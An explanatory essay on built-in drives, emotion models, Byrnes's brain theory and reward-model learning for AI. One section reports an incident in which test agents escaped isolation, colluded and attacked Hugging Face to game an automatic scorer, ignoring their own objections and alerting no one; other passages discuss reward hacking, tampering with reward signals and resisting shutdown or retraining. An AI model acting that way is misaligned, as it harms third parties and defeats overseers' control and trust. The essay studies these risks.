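Only the third version learned to share. In an environment where the agent had to carry food across a small grid, pairs survived about 350 steps when the agent only had information about its partner's need, and over 2,000 when that need added to its own drive. The agent could also learn to infer the need from its partner's outward expressions, by first learning how its own expressions varied with its energy. In a third environment, an agent that ran too low on energy couldn't move, and its partner fetched food and revived it.

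Yoshida and Man chose the weight of one half, and without it the agent with the food gained nothing by sharing. Their experiment therefore shows that an agent can know about a need without caring about it, but not that empathy grows out of vulnerability. They also didn't test an agent with an ordinary reward for keeping both partners alive, which might have done just as well.

### Satisfying, challenging or boring

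Gros's *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria* describes an agent that chooses between chess, Go and a chat room, and rates each activity after finishing it. The agent rates a game as satisfying if it wins, challenging if its estimated chance of winning falls dangerously low at some point, and boring if that chance stays above, for example, 70% throughout. These criteria don't refer to the content of the game, so the agent can apply them to any similar game without new evaluation rules.

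The agent doesn't try to get as much satisfaction as possible. It has a "character", which is a preferred mixture of experiences, and it divides its time so that its actual experiences match the mixture. Suppose it has learned the following about two games:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
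| Preferred mixture ("character") | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

This agent gets exactly its preferred mixture of experiences by splitting its time equally. When no split matches perfectly, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If only 10% of its recent games were challenging because its opponents were weak, the gap from its preferred share, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, acts as a temporary drive towards Go. Gros suggests that a wish to earn money or points could be one more item in the mixture.

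This gives the agent a reason to stop doing one thing and start another, which a single reward often doesn't. An agent that only wanted to win would keep playing whichever game it won most often. But the designer sets the character and decides what counts as a challenge. An agent short of challenges might also make mistakes on purpose to lower its chance of winning. And if doing crosswords and looking for a cure for malaria were equally satisfying, challenging and boring, the agent would have no reason to prefer looking for the cure. Gros ran no experiment, so any gain over plain reward is unmeasured, and he writes that detailed tests of the model have yet to be developed.

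### Emotions as signals for learning

Psychologists use the word "appraisal" for the checks people make on an event, such as whether it is sudden, whether it helps or hinders their goals, and whether they can cope with it. A learning program already has some of the information needed for such checks. Its reward prediction error shows whether things are going better than predicted, and a count of its past visits to a situation shows how new that situation is.

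In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier project that used genetic programming to evolve such signals, including one for novelty and one for predictability. They report that the signals significantly improved performance on several tasks and resembled dimensions that psychologists use, such as valence (how good or bad something seems). An automatic search chose these signals, as it did the liking for boxes. In another model they describe, four appraisal checks predicted which emotions an agent should have. Such a model could help explain human emotion, but it can't set a machine's priorities, because the emotions had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

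Fear can also change how a machine learns. A robot caring for an elderly person can't learn by trial and error to stop her falling down the stairs, because an error could seriously injure her. In *Artificial Emotions for Rapid Online Explorative Learning*, Robertson (2021) proposes a robot that responds to a harmful event by reviewing its memory of the moments just before it. After a dog bite, the robot would learn that a growl and bared teeth are warning signs, and it would notice them immediately the next time. Robertson acknowledges that the approach has so far produced only fairly simple learning.

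The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes fixing a machine's basic evaluations and letting it learn only what leads to them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 position paper, describes an unchangeable "intrinsic cost" that measures an agent's present discomfort and a trainable critic that predicts its future discomfort. If the cost rose whenever a robot's motors overheated, the critic could learn that steep ramps lead to hot motors, and the robot would avoid them even though its designer had never mentioned ramps. The intrinsic cost and the critic are close to reward and a value function with the signs reversed. The designer still writes the intrinsic cost. The paper is a proposal and reports no measured gain over plain reward.

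*Artificial Id* (2026) applies a similar division to language models. The model reasons, while a separate component supplies a drive that determines what the agent keeps pursuing. At present, the software that people write around the model determines much of what the agent keeps pursuing.

### Learning what to put first

Liu and colleagues tested whether a machine can learn its priorities. Their agent was placed on a 3 by 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Picking fruit counted as achievement, and collecting a battery restored the agent's energy. Every action used one unit of energy, and the game ended if the agent ran out of energy or asked for help.

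They trained the agent in two stages. First, it learned to act under any weighting of achievement and energy. Suppose it predicts that going to the tree will bring 5 points of achievement and use 2 points of energy, while going to the box will bring 8 points of energy. With weights of 0.9 for achievement and 0.1 for energy, the tree scores 4.3 and the box 0.8. With the weights reversed, the tree scores −1.3 and the box 7.2. In the second stage, they froze these skills and trained another network to choose the weights at each step. That network's only reward was 1 point for every step the agent survived.

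| How the agent set its priorities | Average steps survived | Average fruits picked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Best fixed weights | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: batteries first, then fruit | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first when it runs low | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The network learned sensible priorities that nobody had specified. For example, in 93% of the situations where it prioritized achievement almost exclusively, no batteries were left to collect. But this is one of the few experiments that directly compare such a system with plain reward, and plain reward did better. It also did better in a larger world with danger zones, by 16.26 steps to 14.81.

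Liu and colleagues explain that this is because the second network can only choose among skills from the first stage, so it can at best equal an ideal agent trained directly on the same goal. They also point out that their agent picked far more fruit than the survival agent. That would be an advantage for someone who wanted fruit as well as survival, but the second network got no reward for fruit. The habit came from the first stage, in which the researchers had made fruit valuable.

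*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated household agents a much broader set of priorities. It adapted the ten basic human values of a psychological theory into seven: physical security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Each agent had a fixed weight for each value. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 3 points of stewardship and playing a game adds 4 points of pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.6 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure scores cleaning at 1.8 and the game at 0.8, so it cleans. If the weights are swapped, the scores are 0.6 and 2.4, so it plays.

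The agents had no assigned task. A language model proposed goals that suited these weights, a critic looked for improvements, and a conventional planning program worked out the actions. The agents gained 17.08 points of value on average, while four other language-model methods given the same descriptions of the values gained between 7.60 and 11.91. Without the critic, Zhang and colleagues' system gained only 12.42, so most of its advantage seems to come from checking plans. The system's behaviour reflected the assigned values no more faithfully than that of the other methods.

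The researchers set the weights and a language model awarded the points, although its scores agreed well with the judgements of 13 volunteers. They didn't compare the system with an agent trained on plain reward. The agent also can't add to its list of what objects do, so it could never discover, for example, that a bowl works as a lid. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think algorithms can't make this kind of discovery, but here the limit comes from the planning program's fixed rules, so a different design might remove it.

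### Anger is not like hunger

Needs with set points may be a poor model of emotions. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's built-in drives, makes this objection to "The Mind in the Wheel", a series of blog posts that identifies emotions with the error signals in homeostatic loops. In the series, an emotion works like a thermostat's signal that a room is too cold.

Byrnes argues that anger isn't an error signal, because angry people often look for more reasons to be angry instead of trying to reduce their anger. Anxious people similarly dwell on everything that might go wrong. Happiness isn't an error signal either. Byrnes prefers to treat pleasure as a signal that something good is happening. Correcting an imbalance is one important case, such as eating when hungry or drinking when thirsty, but a beautiful view is also pleasant and rarely corrects a shortage. One could invent a set point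 for every pleasure, but then the theory would explain nothing.

Even hunger fits the thermostat model only roughly. The brain cells most closely linked to hunger respond to separate signals from the stomach, the gut and body fat, and they affect body heat and pain tolerance as well as appetite. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback, but he doubts that the brain compares a single measurement with a single target.

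Much of this is an objection to a theory of human emotion, and an engineer can still use set points for a robot's battery and temperature. The objection applies more directly to Gros's model, because its "character" amounts to a set point for each emotion. In his model, an angry person who looks for more to be angry about would need to have a target level of anger and be below it.

Set points also give an agent little reason to do open-ended work. Once the agent has reached all of them, its drive is zero, and in Keramati and Gutkin's scheme any further change is a punishment. It will do what it must to stay there, but it has no other reason to learn or make anything. Much human play and research begins when people are fed, warm and safe, as White observed in his criticism of Hull.

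*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that because an agent in an open-ended world can't foresee every threat to its survival, it should build up empowerment, its control over what happens next. A robot whose immediate needs were met would then still have a reason to explore and learn new skills. But it would learn chemistry because that might help keep it running, and it would have the same reason to prevent people from switching it off.

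## How could built-in drives attach to ideas learned later?

A designer can connect a robot's battery gauge directly to its reward, because the designer knows where the gauge is and what its readings mean. Hunger and thirst may work roughly this way. But people also feel shame, pride and loyalty, and no gauge measures what triggers them. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone whose work she admires.

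Some capacity for shame is probably inborn, but the idea of a respected colleague can't be. People learn what a scientist is, and what it means to respect one, long after their genes have had most of their effect on the brain. The neurons that represent these ideas may also be in different places in different people, so genes couldn't specify a connection from those neurons to a feeling of shame. An engineer would have the same difficulty with a robot that formed its own concepts. They might want it to care about fairness, but couldn't say in advance which part of its network would represent fairness.

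### A learner and its teacher

To answer this question, Steven Byrnes first divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and he estimates that it makes up over 90% of the human brain's volume. It produces almost nothing useful at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its wiring. It runs the reflexes a newborn needs and sends the signals, including rewards, that train the learning subsystem.

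Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to manage complicated friendships. Byrnes attributes this difference largely to what their steering subsystems reward.

The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. A mouse will run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Its visual cortex could learn to recognise the shape, but genes can't connect an escape response to cortical neurons that haven't learned anything yet. Mammals also have a second, mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects a few fixed cues such as movement, faces and threats. It can detect a face, but it can't recognise that the face belongs to someone whose work you admire.

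### Predicting one's own reactions

Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls thought assessors connect the two parts. Each assessor learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal for crying, goosebumps or a sweet taste. He suggests there are hundreds or thousands of them, mainly in and around the striatum.

1. The learning subsystem produces a thought, which could be a perception, a memory or a plan.
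2. Each assessor receives activity from many neurons in the learning subsystem and uses it to predict its own signal.
3. The predictions go to the steering subsystem, which combines them with information about pain, hunger and other bodily states. It has no concepts with which to interpret the thought, but it has built-in responses to each kind of prediction.
4. The steering subsystem triggers any reactions that are called for and sends back a valence. A thought with positive valence gets stronger and may start to control behaviour. A thought with negative valence fades, and another replaces it.
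5. Each assessor compares its prediction with what happened. It strengthens connections from neurons that helped the prediction and weakens the others.

For example, suppose the assessor for sweet tastes has only two inputs, a neuron that is active when a child thinks of sweets and one that is active when she thinks of the kitchen. It predicts by adding up the weights of the active neurons. It then changes those weights by half the error, where a sweet taste counts as 1 and no sweet taste as 0.

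| What the child does | Prediction | Sweet taste | New weight for "sweets" | New weight for "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats sweets in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Visits the kitchen and eats nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Eats sweets in the park | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Visits the kitchen and eats nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The weight for sweets is rising towards 1 and the weight for the kitchen is falling towards 0. The genes had to supply only the taste signal and the learning rule, and the child learned the concept of sweets from experience. The "sweets" neuron is also active when the child plans to buy some, so the plan now produces a prediction of sweetness, which makes the plan attractive.

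Byrnes gives crying as an example. Certain neurons represent kittens shivering in cold rain and help him recognise such a scene if he sees it. The crying assessor has learned to use the same neurons, so he can bring on tears by imagining the kittens.

One assessor predicts valence, so it is much like the value function the agent in the corridor learned. The other assessors set the theory apart from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent usually learns to predict only its future reward.

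Shame's original trigger might have been something simple, such as an angry face. After enough scoldings, an assessor could respond to the thought of having annoyed a parent, and years later to the thought of having looked foolish to an eminent scientist. The angry face is a guess. The theory suggests how an innate reaction could spread to learned ideas, but it doesn't yet identify the innate reaction that shame grew out of.

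Byrnes thinks every goal a person pursues depends on both innate drives and learned ideas, so the two subsystems don't correspond to primitive urges and reason. A hunger striker may think of the wish to eat as an animal instinct and the wish for freedom as something higher, but in Byrnes's view the wish for freedom also depends on innate drives. If Byrnes is right, someone with no social instincts might understand injustice perfectly well and have no motive to oppose it.

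### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and they need a way to show that an attack isn't serious, such as bowing in dogs or laughing in rats and people.

Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but nothing else suggests the animal is in real trouble. Tickling a baby fits this description, since someone is grabbing at the baby's body but the baby is otherwise safe. Peekaboo fits it too. A laughter assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before a laugh, and these thoughts become more abstract as the child grows. A pretend monster might come first, followed by a rude word, an awkward silence, and eventually a story that seems about to turn embarrassing but doesn't. Laughter also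 trains the learning subsystem by marking whatever is happening as playful or friendly.

Asterisk reports that researchers have found such circuits by tickling rats. But nobody has shown how tickling connects to jokes, and it is easy to stretch the account to cover cases like puns, where the mild danger is hard to identify.

### Cells, songs and flies

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but he thinks several findings support it. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He would expect this if the learning subsystem needs only a generic structure and a learning rule, while the steering subsystem has to contain detailed information about how a particular species should live. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which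 might require many cell types even if none of them helped train the cortex.

Other studies connect the hypothalamus to social motives more directly. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits there that make isolation unpleasant for mice and lead them to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory found a different group of cells that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies show that innate circuits contribute to social behaviour, but they don't explain how those circuits come to respond to an idea like "colleague".

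Songbirds are a closer example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. As it sings, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song, so a learned memory helps determine the reward signal. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the bird performs the song without correcting it. Marblestone interprets this as the work of something like a thought assessor. The recordings fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a circuit that evolved for song and does nothing else.

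Fruit flies provide evidence that a brain can have many training signals at once. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a part of the brain that learns associations.

In 2012, Shimon Ullman and two colleagues built a computer model of how simple innate cues could lead to more complicated concepts. They proposed that infants have a built-in detector for one object making another move. Whatever causes the movement is usually a hand, so an infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find hands and faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking, without being given the concept of gaze. That helps the infant attend to the same things as a parent.

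### A lever that rats had learned to hate

Perhaps the most striking evidence comes from a salt experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan. Their rats had never been short of salt.

1. Whenever a certain lever appeared in the cage, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats quickly learned to dislike the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.
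2. The researchers injected the rats with chemicals that make the body react as if it were severely short of salt.
3. They showed the rats the lever again, this time without any salty water. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it.

An agent that stored only a single value for the lever couldn't have done this. Suppose it had learned that the lever was worth −1. The injection would change how rewarding salt was, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for bodily needs, but the stored value would stay at −1 until the agent tasted salt again and found it pleasant.

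The rats didn't need that taste. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a similar experiment in which researchers kept salt away from the rats in their new state until the test was over. It also reports that salt-deprived rats will drink a bitter or sour liquid that researchers once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contains salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* notes that the change occurs in animals that have never been short of salt before.

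Byrnes explains the result with two assessors. The valence assessor still predicts something bad, but the other predicts a salty taste. The steering subsystem also receives information about the body's salt level, so it overrides the valence prediction. For example, if the lever predicts a salty taste with a strength of 1, and salt is worth −1 to a well-fed rat and perhaps +1 to a deprived one, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 without any new learning.

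The reward for salt itself changes sign in this way. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste normally pushes the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. After researchers lowered the rats' sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

But other theories can also explain the rats' response to the lever. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes psychologist Frederick Toates's 1980s proposal that a learned cue combines with the body's present state to produce wanting. A planner with a good model of the world could also predict the salty water and work out its current value. The experiment shows that rats remember what a cue leads to, as well as how good or bad it was, but it doesn't show which circuit is responsible. Byrnes has changed his explanation several times and now tells readers to skip an early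 version because of its mistakes.

Still, the lever example is a simpler version of the respected colleague example. Rats didn't evolve among levers, yet an innate appetite became attached to one before the rat had ever felt that appetite. Whether thought assessors exist, how many there are, where they are, and how they would produce anything as complicated as shame are all still conjecture. Marblestone thinks that testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

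### Writing the drives

Byrnes works on this mainly because of AI. He expects engineers to eventually build machines with the same broad design as the brain, and somebody will then have to write their steering subsystem.

He thinks some drives may be necessary for such a machine to become intelligent, and curiosity is his main candidate. A machine that knows nothing needs a reason to explore. Once it knows a lot, it could probably do without the drive, because it would have learned that looking for surprises helps with tasks such as inventing a better solar cell. Curiosity alone would also leave the machine undirected, so it might study patterns in cloud shapes forever and ignore people and technology.

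For this reason, Byrnes suspects that the machine would also need an innate tendency to pay attention to certain things. Human newborns seem to have one, since there is evidence that the brainstem draws their attention to faces and speech. This is a partial answer to the problem of the curious machine that spends years predicting where café customers will sit. A baby drawn to faces learns about people, who can then teach it which questions are important.

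Byrnes doesn't expect compassion, guilt or a sense of justice to appear in AI by default. Engineers would have to discover how these work in people and then decide to include them. They could just as easily install a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

Even if the designers meant well, the reward function could give high scores to something they don't want, which leads to reward hacking. For example, a machine rewarded for increasing a bank balance might commit fraud, even though its learning worked perfectly.

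The other is that the reward function is right but the machine learns to value something else. If the child had eaten sweets only in the kitchen, and had never gone there for any other reason, both weights would have stayed at 0.5. The assessor's predictions would have been perfect up to then, but in a kitchen without sweets it would still have predicted a sweet taste at half strength. In the same way, a machine rewarded whenever it made people happy might learn to value smiles, and nobody would notice until it found a way to produce one without the other.

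A cleverer machine might also interfere with its own steering subsystem, much as Paul Brand's patients switched off the devices that gave them shocks. Better scoring alone would not prevent this, because the machine could understand exactly what the score was for and still prefer to change it.

Marblestone agrees that research should go in this direction. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says that researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (numbers that a learner tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex. Most AI researchers have since moved away from such specific designs. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that simple, general methods with a lot of computing power work better than hand-crafted detail,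 and the success of language models seemed to confirm this.

DiscoRL supports Marblestone's description of the field, since a machine discovered the learning rule but the reward still came from each game's score. "Neglected" is a little strong, because researchers have tried many formulas for curiosity and bodily needs, although the agents they built usually had only a few signals each. The gap in his case is that nobody has shown that a machine with hundreds of built-in signals learns more, or behaves better, than one with a single well-chosen reward.

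### Agents that knew better

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a more urgent case for built-in drives in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). He starts with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Without being told to, roughly 700 then took part in a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

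Zador thinks the most important fact is that the agents understood this was wrong. He quotes one that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." When another agent urged it to continue, it dropped the objection and went back to work. He concludes that the agents knew but did not care, and he defines both words functionally. A system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes its behaviour.

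Independent investigators support much of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They confirmed both numbers and found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The transcripts don't support the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's claim, made three weeks earlier and quoted by Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*, that the agents "didn't know they're cheating" and were just trying to complete their goals.

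The investigation also describes the agents' reasons, which complicate Zador's conclusion. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Part of this effort was pointless, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

But some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

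So the agents did care about something by Zador's own definition, since the needs of other agents changed what they did. A few also cared about the harm and refused to take part. None seems to have cared enough to raise the alarm. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer, says that three agents considered warning a human but that METR found no evidence that any of them tried. "Wrong priorities" therefore describes most of the agents more accurately than "no priorities".

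One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that this might explain their behaviour. If so, their behaviour would be an example of Byrnes's second failure, in which a machine learns a value that is useful in training and applies it where nobody wanted it. But the investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is only a possibility.

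Zador's remedy is drawn from animals, in which he argues that a small set of drives keeps control over a much larger system for thinking. For example, nobody can argue a person out of being hungry. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from huge amounts of text, and only a final round of training rewards them for being helpful and harmless. The Transmitter describes the result as a veneer that can easily be stripped away.

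The comparison is good, and it recalls the patients in Bechara's card game who knew the better choice but didn't make it. But the incident is weak evidence that a brain-like set of drives would have prevented the attack. People have such drives and still join in when hundreds of others are already breaking the rules.

### Do language models need a hypothalamus?

Many AI researchers think machines don't need built-in drives, because a large enough language model may already have the knowledge and internal sophistication it needs. Marblestone concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes doubts that language models will reach true general intelligence, but that is harder to believe after a year in which an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture and a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since neither model has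 anything like a hypothalamus.

But these successes don't show how such models will behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also very capable. Even if a machine doesn't need built-in drives to solve hard problems, it may still need something like them to refrain from attacking other people's servers.

An engineer can train a language model first, then look for its concept of honesty or harm and attach a reward to that. Genes can't work this way because they are fixed before the brain learns its concepts. When a reader suggested rewarding a learned concept in a similar way, Byrnes replied that he had his own version of the idea, which he called a plan for "mediocre" alignment. It wouldn't need thought assessors, but the engineer would have to find the right concept and trust that it kept its meaning in situations the model had never encountered.

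Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. Even if it did, an engineer would want to copy only some human drives, since they include spite and a desire for status as well as kindness. That would require knowing how to separate them.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, warns that models taught in training that their own welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious problem for Man and Damasio's proposal to build machines that protect themselves, but less of a problem for a drive to care about other people. Still, even a machine that cared only about others might resist an engineer who wanted to change its drives, if it expected people to be worse off afterwards.

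The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wants to build concern for others into AI by giving it "maternal instincts". He has become more hopeful about AI because a baby can strongly influence its mother, even though she is far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls Hinton's proposal "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's theory could turn it into a research programme. Scientists could compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, and look for the signals that make an animal care for another.

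Byrnes has also considered a more direct drive, to do whatever the machine's human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to write it. A supervisor's wishes are a learned concept, like "respected colleague", and the machine would have to work them out before any reward could depend on them.

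## Can a machine learn what people value from their judgements?

Nobody knows how to write code for a drive to do what a supervisor wants, but engineers can collect examples of what people choose and train a program to predict their other choices. The predictions can then serve as a reward. Engineers need enough examples to do this, but they do not need a theory of why people value things.

### Reading values from behaviour

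Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Suppose a woman cycles to work along a river, although the main road is shorter. She may like the view, dislike traffic, or want to pass a bakery. Any of these would explain her route, but only the third would give her a reason to change it if the bakery closed. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all routes equally good.

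Researchers therefore have to add an assumption. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes early methods that looked for a reward under which the person's behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin. A method from 2008, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually take the better option but sometimes take a worse one:

P(route) = e^R(route) / (the sum of e^R over all routes)

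Here R is the total reward along a route and e is about 2.718. If three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that the cyclist will take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If she does, a reward of zero for everything no longer fits, because it predicts that she will take each route a third of the time. But rewards of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same percentages, and the percentages don't show whether she likes the view or the bakery.

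Behaviour can also misrepresent what people value. Some of Bechara's patients knew which decks were bad and drew from them anyway. A program that learned values from choices would infer that these patients preferred the bad decks.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A more direct way is to ask people what they think. Scoring an answer out of ten is hard because people have to decide what a seven means, so engineers often ask them to compare answers instead.

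1. A system produces two outputs for the same request, such as two summaries of an article.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A reward model, which is a network trained on many such choices, learns to give each output a score that predicts what people will pick.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The scores in step 3 predict choices through the logistic function, which turns any difference between two scores into a probability:

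P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that 50% of people will prefer each one. Suppose three out of four people prefer summary A to summary B. The score difference that fits best is 1.1, since 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is 0.75. If nine out of ten people prefer a third summary, C, to B, the best-fitting difference between C and B is 2.2. With B's score set at 0, A scores 1.1 and C scores 2.2. C therefore scores 1.1 more than A, so the model predicts that 75% of people would prefer C to A, although nobody has compared them.

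The network calculates scores from the text, so unlike a list of past verdicts, it can score a summary that nobody has read. But a single score doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. If three quarters of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the model learns the same difference in scores as if everybody wavered and picked A three times out of four.

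### Optimising against the score

A reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained to maximize its scores tends to find them. Suppose one answer deserves a 6 but the reward model overrates it by 3, while another deserves an 8 and gets an 8. The worse answer then scores higher, 9 to 8. The more answers a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. At first the large model's score rose as well. With more optimisation it levelled off and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

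For the simplest method, which writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the stand-in's score roughly followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the system would ordinarily write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the true score is 1.6 at a distance of 2, peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5, and is back to 0 at a distance of 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but they didn't remove the effect.

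As of 2026, developers can limit over-optimisation but haven't solved it. They commonly penalise the system for moving far from where it started. They can also avoid learned scores where a program can check the answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that training against such checks has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. This doesn't help with open-ended work such as proposing a research idea, where there is no correct answer to check against. Automatic checks don't end the problem either, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for a way to fool an automatic scorer.

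### Asking a language model what is interesting

A language model has already learned what people find fascinating or dull from an enormous amount of writing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used this to address the weakness of learning progress as a reward, which is that a machine never runs out of things to learn. A robot could keep rearranging the silverware in slightly new ways forever and improve at each one.

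The method uses two filters to choose tasks. The program measures how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and practises the fast-changing tasks more often. It also gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks people would find interesting. The program then multiplies the practice weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. If "collect wood" and "collect seven wood" each start with a weight of 0.2 and the model labels the second boring, its weight drops to 0.0002.

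In the Minecraft-like game Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones (numerical repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood) and 1,023 they treated as impossible. They also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, and in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 made up its own, such as slicing a potato with the knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

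| Tasks learned | Tasks picked at random | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The agent trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because making a pickaxe requires collecting plenty of wood. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model's choices worked almost as well as those of an ideal judge the researchers built for comparison.

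These are good results, but the tests suited the method. It takes little judgement to see that "collect seven wood" is a dull variation on "collect wood", and in the two games the researchers had shown the model examples of the kind of choice they wanted. Results were similar in two other versions of Crafter, one with combined tasks and one with the same task in different words. In the kitchen, the rival methods used random tasks, most of them too difficult, so OMNI's lead may have come partly from easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

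### Tasks without a list

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, took this further by letting language models write the practice worlds as well as the tasks.

1. A language model sees a few related tasks from an archive, including some the agent failed, and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
2. It writes code for the world, the reward, and a separate test of success.
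3. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it if the language model finds it uninteresting.
4. A simulated robot practises the task, starting from skills it learned on a similar one.
5. The task goes into the archive as a success or, after several revised attempts, as a failure.

In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. After they failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. In longer runs, where the researchers skipped training and assumed every task was solvable, the system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks.

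Faldor and colleagues also report that the number of new, interesting and solved tasks kept rising for as long as they could afford to run the system. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this count partly measures the system by its own standard. The program that checked whether robots had done their tasks was also imperfect. Its results matched the judgements of 50 people 72.7% of the time.

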